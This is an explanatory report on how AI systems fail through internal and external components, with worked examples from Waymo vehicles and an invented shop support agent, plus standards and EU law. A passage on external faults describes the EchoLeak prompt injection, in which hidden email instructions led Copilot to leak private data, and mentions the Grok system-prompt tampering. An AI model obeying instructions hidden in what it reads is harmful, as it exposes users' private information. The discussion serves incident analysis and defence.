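# Internal and external components of AI systems as sources of failure

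## What are the parts of an AI system, and what counts as a failure?

An AI system is a model together with the software, hardware and data connections that let it do a job. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which a training process tunes on examples until the outputs become useful. The model only turns numbers into other numbers, so other parts have to supply it with inputs, such as camera images or typed words, and turn its output into actions, such as braking a car or refunding a card payment. Some of these parts belong to whoever built the system, but it also depends on parts that don't, such as a mobile network or another company's database. A failure can start in either kind of part, and it is often hard to tell which.

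The rest of this report uses two examples. The first is a driverless car like those operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, and is based on Waymo's published descriptions. The second is a customer-support agent, a program that uses a language model to answer a shop's customers and looks up their orders through an outside service. The shop, its customers and any figures about them are invented.

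### A dark traffic light, from sensor to brakes

Suppose the car approaches a junction where a power cut has put out the traffic lights. Three kinds of sensor register the scene. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), cameras read street signs and the colours of lights, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) captures three-dimensional shape, and radar tracks speed and keeps working through heavy rain, fog or dust. A stored high-definition map adds what Waymo already knew about the road, and the company treats it as one more input alongside the sensors.

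Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the car's models fit together. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar readings over time into objects, their properties and embeddings, which are learned numerical summaries. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, uses the camera images to handle rare scenes whose meaning matters more than their geometry, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. Waymo considers such models too slow for real-time control, so this one provides hints and does not steer. Both components feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car. A separate onboard validation layer checks these paths against physical limits and traffic law before anything reaches the steering and brakes. If a traffic signal is dark, the car should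 treat the junction as a four-way stop.

Usually the car gets through without help. Sometimes its software sends a question over the network to a remote-assistance worker. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the worker gives advice, which the software can use or reject. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. In February 2026, about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. So at a single junction the car may depend on a network connection, a person in another city, and the staff and software that keep its map current, and it also has to cope with the city's power cut.

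### A customer's message, from prompt to reply

A customer types that she wants to return a water bottle. Her message is the user prompt, the text or other input a user gives the system during use. The shop's developers do not choose its wording and cannot know it in advance.

The message first reaches the scaffolding, the code that assembles a model's inputs, handles its outputs and connects it to tools. Scaffolding is ordinary software and behaves the same way each time, given the same input and state. Here it puts a system prompt before the customer's message and attaches a list of the tools the model may use.

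A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer or deployer gives a language model. For example, the retail policy in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) requires the agent to establish the customer's identity by email, or by name and zip code, even if she has already supplied a user ID. The agent must also list the details of a return and get an explicit yes before making it. A model usually follows such instructions, but the prompt alone cannot guarantee that it will.

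The scaffolding then sends the whole bundle to a hosted model, which another organisation runs and the shop accesses over a network. The shop has no copy of the weights, so if the provider's servers go down, the agent stops working.

The next five steps follow OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*. The scaffolding sends its request to the model, which returns a tool call, meaning a function's name and the values to pass to it, such as "look up order" and an order number. The shop's code, not the model, executes the call, in this case by querying the outside company that keeps the order records. The code then sends the result back to the model in a second request. The model returns either a reply for the customer or another tool call, in which case the process repeats.

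*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test environment much like this one, with 500 simulated customer records, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which can change the records. The agent can reach the database only through the tools. A second language model plays the customer, who cannot see the exchanges between the agent and the tools, just as a real customer normally cannot.

### From fault to failure

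*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines terms for how computing systems go wrong. A *failure* is an event in which the delivered service, meaning the system's behaviour as its users perceive it, departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the judged or supposed cause of an error, and it may lie inside or outside the system. The definition says "judged or supposed" because every cause has causes of its own, and someone has to decide where to stop tracing them.

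A developer writes scaffolding for the support agent that reads only the first page of results from the order service, which lists a customer's ten oldest orders. That line of code is a fault. It lies dormant for months because every customer has ten orders or fewer. When a customer with 14 orders opens a chat, the fault becomes active, and the text that the scaffolding assembles for the model lacks her four latest orders. The incomplete text is an error. If she asks about a coat she bought two years ago, the agent answers correctly and nobody notices the error. If she asks whether the boots she ordered last week have shipped, the agent replies that she has no such order, and only then has the system failed.

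Other standards define these words differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765:2017, which defines an error as an erroneous state or a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault as the manifestation of an error in software. Under those definitions, a developer's slip can be the error and the bad line of code the fault, so the error comes before the fault. This report uses the definitions of Avižienis and colleagues throughout, in which the order is fault, error, failure.

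A real case fits the chain closely, although the report on it does not use these terms. On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole in an alley while pulling over at low speed. In its recall filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo listed four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, 2024). The pole had to stand within the road's boundaries, with no hard road edge on the map between it and the driveable surface. The perception software had to give the pole a low "damage score". The pole also had to be in the car's intended path, with no other object nearby that the car would avoid anyway. All 672 recalled vehicles had the defect, and the filing's chronology records one collision.

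The gap in the map and the weakness in the scoring software look like faults that were dormant on nearly every street. The low score given to that pole was an error, a wrong value inside the car. The collision needed all four conditions, so removing any one would have prevented it. Waymo changed the software and the map.

Avižienis and colleagues call a fault elusive when nobody can systematically reproduce the conditions that activate it. Language models produce behaviour that looks similar from outside, so one successful test is weak evidence that a request will work again. In tests by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have since surpassed, completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single try. The chance that it would complete the same task on all eight tries averaged only about 25%. Each try began with the same task instructions and database, and the results differed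 because of random sampling in the models.

Faults can also come from outside the system. Avižienis and colleagues add a fourth term for these cases, *vulnerability*, which means an internal fault that lets an external fault harm the system. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped in Austin on 12 January 2026 for a school bus that was loading pupils. The car's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, without a crash.

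If the system is only the car itself, the worker's wrong answer was an external fault. Where to draw that boundary is a separate question. On these definitions, an external fault does harm only through a vulnerability, so the worker's mistake cannot be the whole explanation. Something in the car let a mistaken "No" outweigh the flashing lights of a bus directly ahead. The cause is still unknown, because the account from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, is preliminary and gives no probable cause.

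The same event was also a failure of the remote-assistance service. In Avižienis and colleagues' scheme, one component's failure is a fault for whatever receives its output. If the order service sends the shop the wrong delivery date, the order service has failed and the support agent has met an external fault, which it may still catch.

Whether something counts as a failure depends on what the system is for, and a written specification can get that wrong. An agent could follow every line of its system prompt and still not give a customer the refund she was owed. Avižienis and colleagues count that as a failure and attribute it to a fault in the specification. They acknowledge that failures can be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise one only by its consequences.

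### Wrong, late and missing output

The most familiar failure is wrong output, which Avižienis and colleagues call a content failure. A system can read its input correctly and still act wrongly, as an empty Waymo car did on 20 April 2026 at a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and carried on.

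Different errors can also cause similar behaviour. In May 2026, seven Waymo cars around San Francisco drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The two errors would look alike from the roadside but need different repairs, and Waymo's update addressed both.

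Late output is a timing failure, even when the content is right. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the Saturday of the outage, but that requests for human confirmation spiked and formed a backlog. Some answers came late enough to add to the congestion. A car waiting for confirmation can block a junction, even if the answer it eventually gets is correct. The support agent has more time to respond, since a customer will tolerate a delay of a few seconds, though not ten minutes.

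A system can also fail by producing no output. Avižienis and colleagues call it a halt when the service stops changing in any way users can perceive, and silence when nothing arrives. A chat window that stays blank because the hosted model is unreachable is a silent failure. They classify an intentional halt separately, as a shutdown, when someone with the authority to order it does so. Waymo's pause of its San Francisco service during the outage, when it sent the cars back to their depots, was a shutdown in this sense.

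### Failures without a warning

A customer who sees a blank chat window at least knows that something is wrong. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish signalled failures, in which a mechanism detects the loss of service and gives a warning, from unsignalled failures, which give no warning to the user or the next component. The detector can also fail, either by missing a failure or by raising a false alarm.

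*τ-bench* enforces some of its rules in code but not others. If the agent tries to use a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the database tool returns "Error: payment not found". In the airline version of the test, the free baggage allowance depends on membership status and cabin class, but no code checks that the agent applies it correctly. The agent fills in how many bags the passenger must pay for, and if the number is wrong, the booking still goes through without an error.

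A fluent wrong answer from a language model is usually of this second kind. The model writes its reply a word or part of a word at a time, choosing each from the likely continuations of the text so far. It uses the same procedure whether the resulting sentence is true or false, and a false sentence can be just as grammatical and polite as a true one. The model's internal probabilities may reflect some uncertainty, but the customer sees only the words. The scaffolding also has little information with which to detect the error, because it receives well-formed text either way. OpenAI offers a useful "strict" setting that makes tool calls keep to the required format, but a correctly formatted order number can still belong to someone else.

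This is only a tendency, and a model's output sometimes expresses uncertainty. Developers can also add a detector, such as code that compares any delivery date in the reply with the date on record. This works for facts in the shop's database, but it is much harder to write a check for an explanation of why a parcel is late, or for advice on whether a coat will survive the wash. Waymo's validation layer has an easier task in one respect, because code can test a proposed path against the laws of physics.

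The model can also fail to pass on an error that another component reports. Under OpenAI's scheme, the result of a tool call, including any error code, goes back to the model as a string, which the model interprets. Suppose the order service breaks down and returns an error code, and the model takes this to mean that the customer's boots have not shipped yet. It tells her so, and she has no reason to doubt it, even though the order service reported its failure.

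## Where does an AI system end and its environment begin?

When an order service breaks down and an AI support agent that relies on it gives a customer a wrong answer, the shop and its supplier may blame each other. Part of the dispute is factual, such as whether the service returned an error code. The rest depends on whether the service counts as part of the agent or as something the agent uses, which logs can't settle. Engineers, regulators and researchers draw this boundary in different places because they need it for different purposes.

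### Ways to draw the boundary

Avižienis and colleagues define a system as an entity that interacts with other entities, which may be hardware, software, people or the physical world. Those other entities are its environment, and the boundary is the frontier between the two. For a system in use, the environment consists of the physical world, administrators, users, companies that provide services to the system, intruders, and infrastructure, including power, communication links and information sources such as GPS.

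This definition describes what lies outside a system's boundary but doesn't specify where the boundary is. Every component is itself a system with its own boundary, and can be subdivided until further detail can't be made out or doesn't interest anyone. So an analyst has to name the system first. If it is the language model alone, the scaffolding is part of the environment. In the Austin school-bus case, an analyst could legitimately choose either the car or Waymo's ride service as the system. The remote worker who answered "No" was outside the car but part of the service.

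An AI system can also be divided by what its parts do. *How artificial intelligence works*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, presents a description that its expert group wrote in 2018. Sensors collect raw data from the environment, operational logic turns the data into predictions, recommendations or decisions, and actuators use these to change the environment. All three are inside the system. Sensors and actuators can be people as well as machines, so the remote worker might count as one of the car's sensors. Member countries approved a revised definition of an AI system in November 2023, and a later memorandum clarified it (OECD, 2024). However, the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems is based on the 2018 description.

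Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, uses a much narrower boundary based on control. The agent is whatever makes the choices, and anything it cannot change at will belongs to the environment. A robot's motors, joints and sensing hardware therefore usually fall outside the agent, even though they are part of the same machine. The controller can send a motor a command but cannot decide how the motor will respond. The calculation of the reward is also outside, since an agent that could rewrite its own score would have no task left. Having complete information about something does not make it part of the agent. A chess program has all the rules of chess available to it, but they belong to its environment because it cannot change them.

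Textbooks differ on whether "agent" means the decision-maker alone or the whole machine. *Agents and Environments*, part of an online AI textbook, uses it for the whole machine. It divides an agent into a controller and a body, and counts the sensors and actuators as part of the body, so they are inside the agent.

Where we draw the boundary between agent and environment can change mathematical results as well as labels. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers a pre-processing step, meaning code that simplifies an input before the learning program receives it. A theorist can count that step as part of the agent or the environment. This choice causes problems for the value function, which gives the total reward a program can expect from each situation onwards.

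Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best possible driving gives a car an expected reward of 10 at a clear junction and 2 at a blocked one, and that the two junctions are equally common. The pre-processing step shrinks the camera image so much that they look identical. If the step is part of the agent, there are still two situations, worth 10 and 2, but if it is part of the environment, the agent faces only one, worth at most the average of 6. The "optimal value" in a theorem therefore depends on where we draw the boundary, even when the car and the road stay the same.

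NIST, the US standards institute, defines a system's boundary administratively. Its authorisation boundary includes all the components of an information system that an official is to authorise for operation, and excludes separately authorised systems connected to it. Two identical pieces of software can fall on opposite sides of the boundary because one already has its own authorisation. An identifiable official has therefore accepted responsibility for everything inside the boundary, though its placement may look arbitrary to an engineer.

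FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, used such boundaries and then dropped them. Its *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* (2025), the draft that proposed the change, gives two reasons. First, the idea came from older information systems, which often had a physical or logical perimeter to contain the flow of information. Second, when an agency authorises its own use of a cloud service, the boundary always includes some of the agency's equipment and staff, so it never matches what FedRAMP certified. The draft also quotes federal guidance that gives agencies "significant flexibility" in deciding what an information system is and where it ends.

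The replacement, set out in FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), is a test of likely effect. A provider must include every information resource likely to handle federal customer data, or likely to affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the data its service handles. FedRAMP launched the rules on 24 June 2026, and providers have been able to adopt them since 4 July 2026. Existing certifications come under them from 1 January 2027, with a grace period until the first independent assessment begun after that date.

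*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives people who investigate harm involving AI agents a way to classify its causes, rather than the parts of a system. System factors come from an agent's development and stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding. Contextual factors belong to a particular deployment and cover the task, the tools and the information the agent uses. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handles these factors, such as overlooking an important input.

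Ezell and colleagues admit that the line between system and context can be unclear. A reward function is part of the system, yet it encodes a goal that comes from the task. They would let an investigator file it under either heading, or both, depending on which helps to find a repair. That is sensible for a single investigation, but two careful investigators can file the same cause differently, so readers would need to be cautious about counts of "system" and "contextual" causes taken from many reports.

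### Six parts, six placements

To compare the schemes on one system, suppose the shop installs returns kiosks. Each kiosk has a camera, owned and run by the shop, that photographs the returned item. A small image model, which the shop trained and whose weights it holds, then classifies the item as damaged or undamaged. The support agent still uses a hosted language model with a system prompt from the shop's developers, and it answers whatever customers type. It can also tell them where a parcel is, using the position the delivery van calculates from GPS signals.

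Suppose too that a federal agency buys all this as a cloud service to issue uniforms to its staff. An official authorises the shop's own equipment and software as one system, and the hosted model already has a separate authorisation.

| Part | Interaction | Function | Control | Authorisation | Likely effect on data | Incident factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Inside | Inside | Outside | Inside | Inside | Unclear |
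| Image model's weights | Inside | Inside | Inside for that model's decisions | Inside | Inside | System |
| System prompt | Inside | Arguable | Outside | Inside | Inside | System |
| User prompt | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | It is the protected data | Contextual |
| Hosted model | Outside | Inside | Inside for that model's decisions | Outside | Inside | System |
| GPS signal | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside | Inside only if errors are likely to affect the data | Contextual |

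A few of these placements, such as GPS in the environment and the system prompt among the system factors, come directly from the sources. The others come from applying a definition to the invented shop, and some of those are debatable. In the interaction column, "the system" means everything the shop built or runs.

The camera is outside the system only under the control scheme, because the image model cannot change what the lens does to the light. Ezell and colleagues do not discuss cameras, but a camera fault could fall under either of their two headings. A badly chosen lens in every kiosk would be a lasting design problem, and so a system factor. A thumbprint on one lens in one shop looks more like a condition of that deployment.

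Every scheme counts the weights as part of the system, although applying the control rule to them takes some common sense. Read literally, the rule would put them in the environment, because a model in use normally can't alter its own weights. But the weights determine what the model chooses, and without them there would be no agent. The control scheme also draws the boundary around one decision-maker at a time. The hosted model is part of the image model's environment when the image model accepts or rejects a pair of boots, and the image model is part of the hosted model's environment when the hosted model writes to the customer about the boots.

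Whether the system prompt is part of the AI system depends on the definition used. The shop wrote the prompt and stores it, so it is inside the shop's system. The model cannot change it, so under the control scheme it is outside the agent. The OECD account could support either answer, because a system prompt usually contains both rules and objectives. That account treats rules that people supply, such as driving rules, as inputs to an AI system, while the operational logic works towards a given set of objectives.

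In May 2025, someone modified the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to direct it to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok then raised the subject in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues count the prompt change as a system factor, but an analyst who drew the system's boundary around the model alone would have to call it an external fault.

All the schemes except FedRAMP's test treat the user prompt as external. Under FedRAMP's test, a message typed by an agency employee may be data that the rules protect, and the scope then consists of whatever handles it. Once the scaffolding has stored a message, the message also becomes part of the system's state, by Avižienis and colleagues' definition of state. A misleading prompt can therefore be an external fault that leads to an internal error, such as a wrong order number that the scaffolding copies from it.

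The accounts differ most on the hosted model. The interaction scheme places it outside the system because the shop only receives a service from it. The OECD account places it inside because it supplies much of the operational logic, whoever owns that logic. It is outside the NIST boundary because it has its own authorisation, but FedRAMP's test includes it because it receives the agency's messages. Ezell and colleagues treat problems with a model's training as system factors, regardless of who hosts the model. Whichever account is used, the shop cannot repair the model, but its customers will regard the model's mistakes as the shop's.

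Almost every account places the GPS signal outside the system, but the receiver in the van is a sensor, so the OECD account places it inside. Whether FedRAMP's test applies depends largely on the consequences of a wrong position. It applies if the error is likely to put false delivery records into the agency's data, but not if it merely sends a van round the block.

The interaction scheme is the most useful of the six for tracing a failure because it works for any choice of system. But the analyst has to state that choice at the start and keep to it. If the system is "the car" at the start of an account and "the ride service" by the end, a fault that was external can become internal without anybody noticing.

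### Does a boundary based on influence ever end?

An obvious objection to drawing a system's boundary around whatever can affect it is that the system then seems to include most of the world, and any narrower boundary seems arbitrary. The shop's service runs on servers, which need electricity from a grid that depends on its engineers and the weather. The chips in those servers came from a factory that needed clean water.

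FedRAMP's rules give a practical answer by counting only likely effects on the federal data that the service handles. The chip factory's water supply affects the shop's servers in some sense, but it is unlikely to expose or corrupt an agency's uniform orders.

Metadata, which is data about other data, is in scope only if it meets the same test. Software that the provider delivers for an agency to install on its own machines, and does not fully manage, is outside FedRAMP. For a third-party resource that meets the test, the provider must document how it uses and configures the resource, why it needs it, what reduces the possible effect on the data, and what other controls compensate for the remaining risk. The shop would have to document all this for its hosted model, but not for every company that supplies the model's host.

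FedRAMP's 2025 draft handled outside services differently. If a service already had a FedRAMP certification, only the provider's configuration and use of it were in scope. Otherwise, every aspect of it that met the test was in scope. That would have stopped the chain at any service that someone else had already assessed, much as NIST's definition does.

This answers the objection in practice, because a provider can finish its list and an assessor can challenge an item on it. But where to stop the list is still a judgement, because the rules don't give a number for "likely". Availability is the hardest part. A power cut of some length is quite likely over ten years and would certainly make the data unreachable for a while, so a strict reader could put the electricity supply back on the list.

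The FedRAMP limits also suit only one purpose, protecting federal data. A kiosk door that trapped a customer's hand would not affect that data, so the door mechanism could be out of scope. An engineer who used the FedRAMP list as a safety boundary would then miss the door mechanism.

Another reply to the objection is to treat influence as a matter of degree. Avižienis and colleagues describe one system's dependence on another as ranging from none to total, where total dependence means that any failure of the second system makes the first fail. An analyst can then rank external dependencies and study the strongest without first deciding which of them are really part of the system.

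"Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" defines trust as accepted dependence. The acceptance may be written into a contract, unthinking, or even unwilling if there is no alternative. The paper measures one system's trust in another by how far the first lacks the means to tolerate the second's failures. By that measure, a company that relies on one hosted model with no fallback trusts its provider a great deal, even if its managers say they don't.

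### Stating what the environment should be like

An operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work properly, such as the weather or the language its customers write in. The boundary between a system and its environment does not specify these conditions. The term comes from automated driving, where the domain covers factors such as physical infrastructure and environmental conditions. Evidence that a driving system is safe on a highway in clear weather does not show that it is safe in a city or in bad weather.

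Khlaaf proposes extending the idea to AI systems in general. She argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risk across all of them. Aviation regulators likewise approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not a "generic" aircraft. Under her proposal, developers would describe the application, the people involved and their roles, and the routes by which harm could arise or enter, such as sensors, training data and interfaces. They would also describe the assets at stake and the legally protected characteristics of those affected, such as age and disability. Each intended use of a general-purpose model would need its own risk assessment.

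A hypothetical domain for the support agent might state that customers write in English or Spanish, that the order service answers within three seconds, and that only the shop's staff can edit the product descriptions the model reads. The scaffolding can check the first two conditions by detecting the language of each message and timing the order service, and it can pass a customer who writes in Polish to a human. It can't easily detect whether a stranger has edited a product description, so the third condition is an assumption, and the agent will carry on as usual if it is false. Developers also make assumptions about test environments, and in 2026 some tests that they had believed to be isolated from the internet were not.

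Writing a domain down also affects how people judge a failure. If the agent fails although every stated condition held, the shop can't blame unusual circumstances. If a condition did not hold, the developers may still be at fault, because they may have described the environment badly. Avižienis and colleagues count omissions from the description of the use environment as specification faults. So a company cannot escape responsibility just by writing a very narrow domain and selling the product to everyone.

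The idea works less well for text than for roads. Engineers can list road types and measure rainfall, but they have no comparable measure of an ordinary customer message. Khlaaf's categories give an assessor a good list of things to examine before release, but they don't help a running agent recognise that a conversation has left the conditions the agent was designed for.

### Does an external fault need an internal weakness?

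Engineers can't stop storms, power cuts or criminals, so it would help if outside events could cause harm only through vulnerabilities that engineers could fix. The argument that this is true goes roughly as follows. An external fault can affect a system only by crossing its boundary, and a system that correctly handled everything that crossed it would stay in a correct state. So if an external fault leads to an error, some part of the system mishandled it or had no protection against it, and that part is a vulnerability.

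Avižienis and colleagues first call the prior presence of a vulnerability "necessary" for an external fault to cause an error, but later write that external faults "usually" need one. They compare an intruder who exploits a software flaw with radiation that disturbs a chip that lacks shielding, and in both cases the designer could have done something about the weakness beforehand. A service outage shows why the difference between "necessary" and "usually" matters.

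Suppose the order service goes down for an hour. The agent needs live records to say where a parcel is, and nothing in the shop's code can produce them. One could say the internal fault is that the shop kept no backup copy of the records. Avižienis and colleagues allow a vulnerability to result from a deliberate decision to limit protection for economic reasons. But more protection would have helped in almost any outage, so on this reading every harmful outage implies a vulnerability. The strong claim then cannot be false, and it no longer helps an engineer choose what to repair.

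A better test is what the shop set out to provide. If it promised parcel information at all hours but relied on one supplier with no fallback, the design is faulty. If it accepted that the service would sometimes be down for an hour, and the agent tells customers that it can't reach the records, the customers have lost something and the agent has partly failed, but the shop has nothing to fix. This looks like a real exception to the strong version.

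Ezell and colleagues illustrate contextual factors with an imaginary support agent that looks up order histories to give personal advice. Rate limits, which cap how many requests an outside service will accept, sometimes block the lookup, and the agent gives generic advice instead. If it doesn't mention the missing history, a customer may take the generic advice for personal advice. The rate limit explains the missing history but not the agent's failure to mention it, which the shop could have prevented with a simple check in the scaffolding. That weakness is therefore internal, even though the trouble began outside the system.

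A hostile document is a stronger case for the argument. EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to a user's email. Researchers found that a malicious email with hidden instructions could get Copilot's language model to reveal private information without the user doing anything. This is a form of prompt injection, text that makes a language model follow instructions its operator or user did not authorise. Ezell and colleagues list the email, which came from outside, as a contextual factor. They list the failure of Copilot's scaffolding to filter the malicious input or detect the harmful output as a system factor.

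Microsoft addressed the exploit after the researchers reported it. It could not stop people from writing such emails, so it had to make the repair in its own system. The repair is good evidence that the system had a weakness, and stronger evidence than the outage, because it corrected a specific defect.

It is hard to say exactly where the weakness in Copilot lay because, according to Ezell and colleagues, the public advisories leave out the information that would show how and why it complied with the hidden commands. Copilot may have failed to distinguish those commands from the user's request, or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway. An agent's permissions can also be a weakness. Ezell and colleagues list excessive tool access as a separate problem, since an attacker can exploit any privilege the agent has, including those it does not need for its task.

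The choice of boundary affects where an analyst looks for the vulnerability. A shop that uses a hosted model cannot retrain it to resist hostile text. If the shop treats the model as external, its own vulnerability consists of what it lets the model read and do, both of which it can change. The model's provider, analysing the same incident with the model as the system, would look for the vulnerability in the training.

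Both cases fit the weaker wording. An external fault usually needs an internal vulnerability to produce a wrong or dangerous action, so it is worth looking for one whenever that happens. A loss of service may require only that the system depended on something that stopped working. A vulnerability does not excuse whoever caused the external fault. The sender of a hostile email is responsible for it even if the recipient's software had no filter.

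### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act deals with outside faults and outside suppliers in separate articles. Both articles apply to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that covers safety components of some regulated products and certain sensitive uses, such as a bank's scoring of a person's creditworthiness. The shop's support agent would probably not qualify as high-risk.

The fourth paragraph of Article 15, as given in *Article 15 accuracy robustness and cybersecurity*, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or in its environment, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. It also requires technical and organisational measures to achieve this. A bank therefore can't answer a complaint simply by showing that the bad data came from a credit agency. But the paragraph doesn't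 require a guarantee of resilience, and it sets no figure for how much is enough.

The same article covers deliberate attacks. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 15*, which itself has no legal force, mentions measures against data and model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data or the model, and against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article also requires providers to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so a buyer can compare the declared accuracy with the system's accuracy in use.

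artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, which covers suppliers, defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. Legal responsibility for the whole system therefore depends largely on whose name is on it, even if most of the parts came from elsewhere. The maker of a regulated product can likewise become the provider if it sells the product with a high-risk AI safety component under its own name.

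The fourth paragraph requires the provider and a supplier to agree in writing on the necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance. These must follow "the generally acknowledged state of the art", in the wording that activeMind.legal reproduces. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from CERRE, a European research centre on regulation, explains that the agreement is meant to ensure that a provider relying on other companies' inputs can still meet its own obligations under the Act. If the bank uses a hosted model, for example, it can hardly show that its system copes with changes to the model unless the model's owner tells it about them.

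The text in the European Commission's *Article 25* is marked "amended" and includes AI models among the things a supplier may provide. The version at activeMind.legal lists AI systems, tools, services, components and processes, but not models. The practical change may be small, since CERRE interprets "components" as including models. The duty also applies before the system is in use. *Recital 88*, an explanatory paragraph of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, mentions suppliers who help with training, retraining, testing and integration into software.

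A written agreement suits a commercial supplier, but it is hard to see how one would work for a GPS signal, which anyone with a receiver can use without a contract. For a dependency like that, the provider has to build in the resilience required by Article 15 itself. CERRE also warns that AI supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles set out in the Act.

None of these duties applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the listed areas of use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that fall under EU product-safety law.

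## How do sensors cause AI systems to fail?

A sensor turns something physical, such as light or distance, into numbers. A driverless car's models receive only those numbers, so a wrong number can do as much harm as a wrong map. A sensor can fail because it is dirty, worn or badly mounted. It can also work as intended but have little to measure because of fog or low sun. A mechanic can clean or realign a camera, but the car's software has to detect fog and slow the car down. Fog is always external to the AI system, while the camera may be internal or external, depending on where an analyst draws the boundary.

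### From a scene to an action

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) towards a broken-down van in its lane. The figures in this and later worked examples are invented.

Light from a van passes through a camera's lens to a chip covered in pixels. Each pixel collects light for a few thousandths of a second and records how much arrived, up to a maximum. If light from a low sun fills a pixel, anything brighter gives the same reading, and no later step can recover the lost detail.

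The camera's electronics then adjust the brightness, reduce noise and compress the image. Software adds a timestamp and uses the camera's calibration, a stored record of its position and angle on the car, to convert each pixel into a direction. A model turns the processed image into an estimate, such as "van, 50 metres ahead". The planning software uses that estimate to choose an action, in this case braking.

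Lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse, and each nanosecond of delay corresponds to about 15 centimetres.

Each stage normally passes on its result without the evidence behind it. The planner receives a position for the van but no information about how murky the picture was, unless engineers have added a way to pass that on. A foggy picture also has the right number of pixels in the right format, so the model will return an estimate as usual. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, warns that models cannot reliably detect when their input is unlike anything in their training data.

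### Faults in the device

Suppose a garage replaces the car's windscreen and leaves the camera behind it turned 1 degree to the left. The calibration still describes the old angle, so the software places everything 1 degree too far to the right. For an object 50 metres away, the sideways error is

50 × tan(1°) ≈ 0.87 metres.

A small error in a sensor's angle is enough to make a cyclist at the edge of the car's path appear just outside it. The resulting position error grows with distance, from about 17 centimetres at 10 metres to 1.75 metres at 100 metres, so a test in a garage could easily miss it.

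If a camera is tilted up or down and the tilt isn't recorded, the system can badly misjudge distance. A simple single-camera method estimates an object's distance from how far below the horizon it touches the road. For a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, a van 50 metres away touches the road about 1.7 degrees below the horizon. If the tilt makes that angle look 1 degree smaller, the estimated distance rises to about 120 metres. If it makes the angle look 1 degree larger, the estimate falls to about 32 metres. Modern systems also use other clues, which reduces the error, but small angles still matter a great deal at long range.

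Timing errors also become position errors. If a timestamp is wrong by 100 milliseconds, a car moving at 20 metres per second misjudges its distance from the van by

20 × 0.1 = 2 metres.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary van. Its camera takes a picture when the van is 50 metres away, but the timestamp is 100 milliseconds too late. The software therefore places the van 50 metres away at a time when it is really 48 metres away. If the van were an oncoming car travelling at the same speed, the gap would close twice as fast and the error would double to 4 metres. A constant timing error is hard to notice because it shifts successive positions by the same amount, so the speed calculated from them is still correct.

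Drift is a slow change in a sensor's readings as it ages, heats up or shakes loose. The lamp in one of the shop's returns kiosks might yellow over a year until the image model starts to classify clean white shirts as stained. Nothing has stopped working, so no error message appears. Dirt can also build up slowly on a lens, which the National Academies list among the causes of distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. They add that even an update to a sensor's software can cause this mismatch. An update that sharpened the kiosk's pictures, for example, might make the shop's model less accurate.

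Lost data is easier to detect if the software knows how often to expect it. When a camera that should send 30 images a second sends none, a timer can raise an alarm. A camera that keeps sending its last good image is more dangerous. The images arrive on time and in the correct format, but they show the road as it was several seconds ago, when it was clear.

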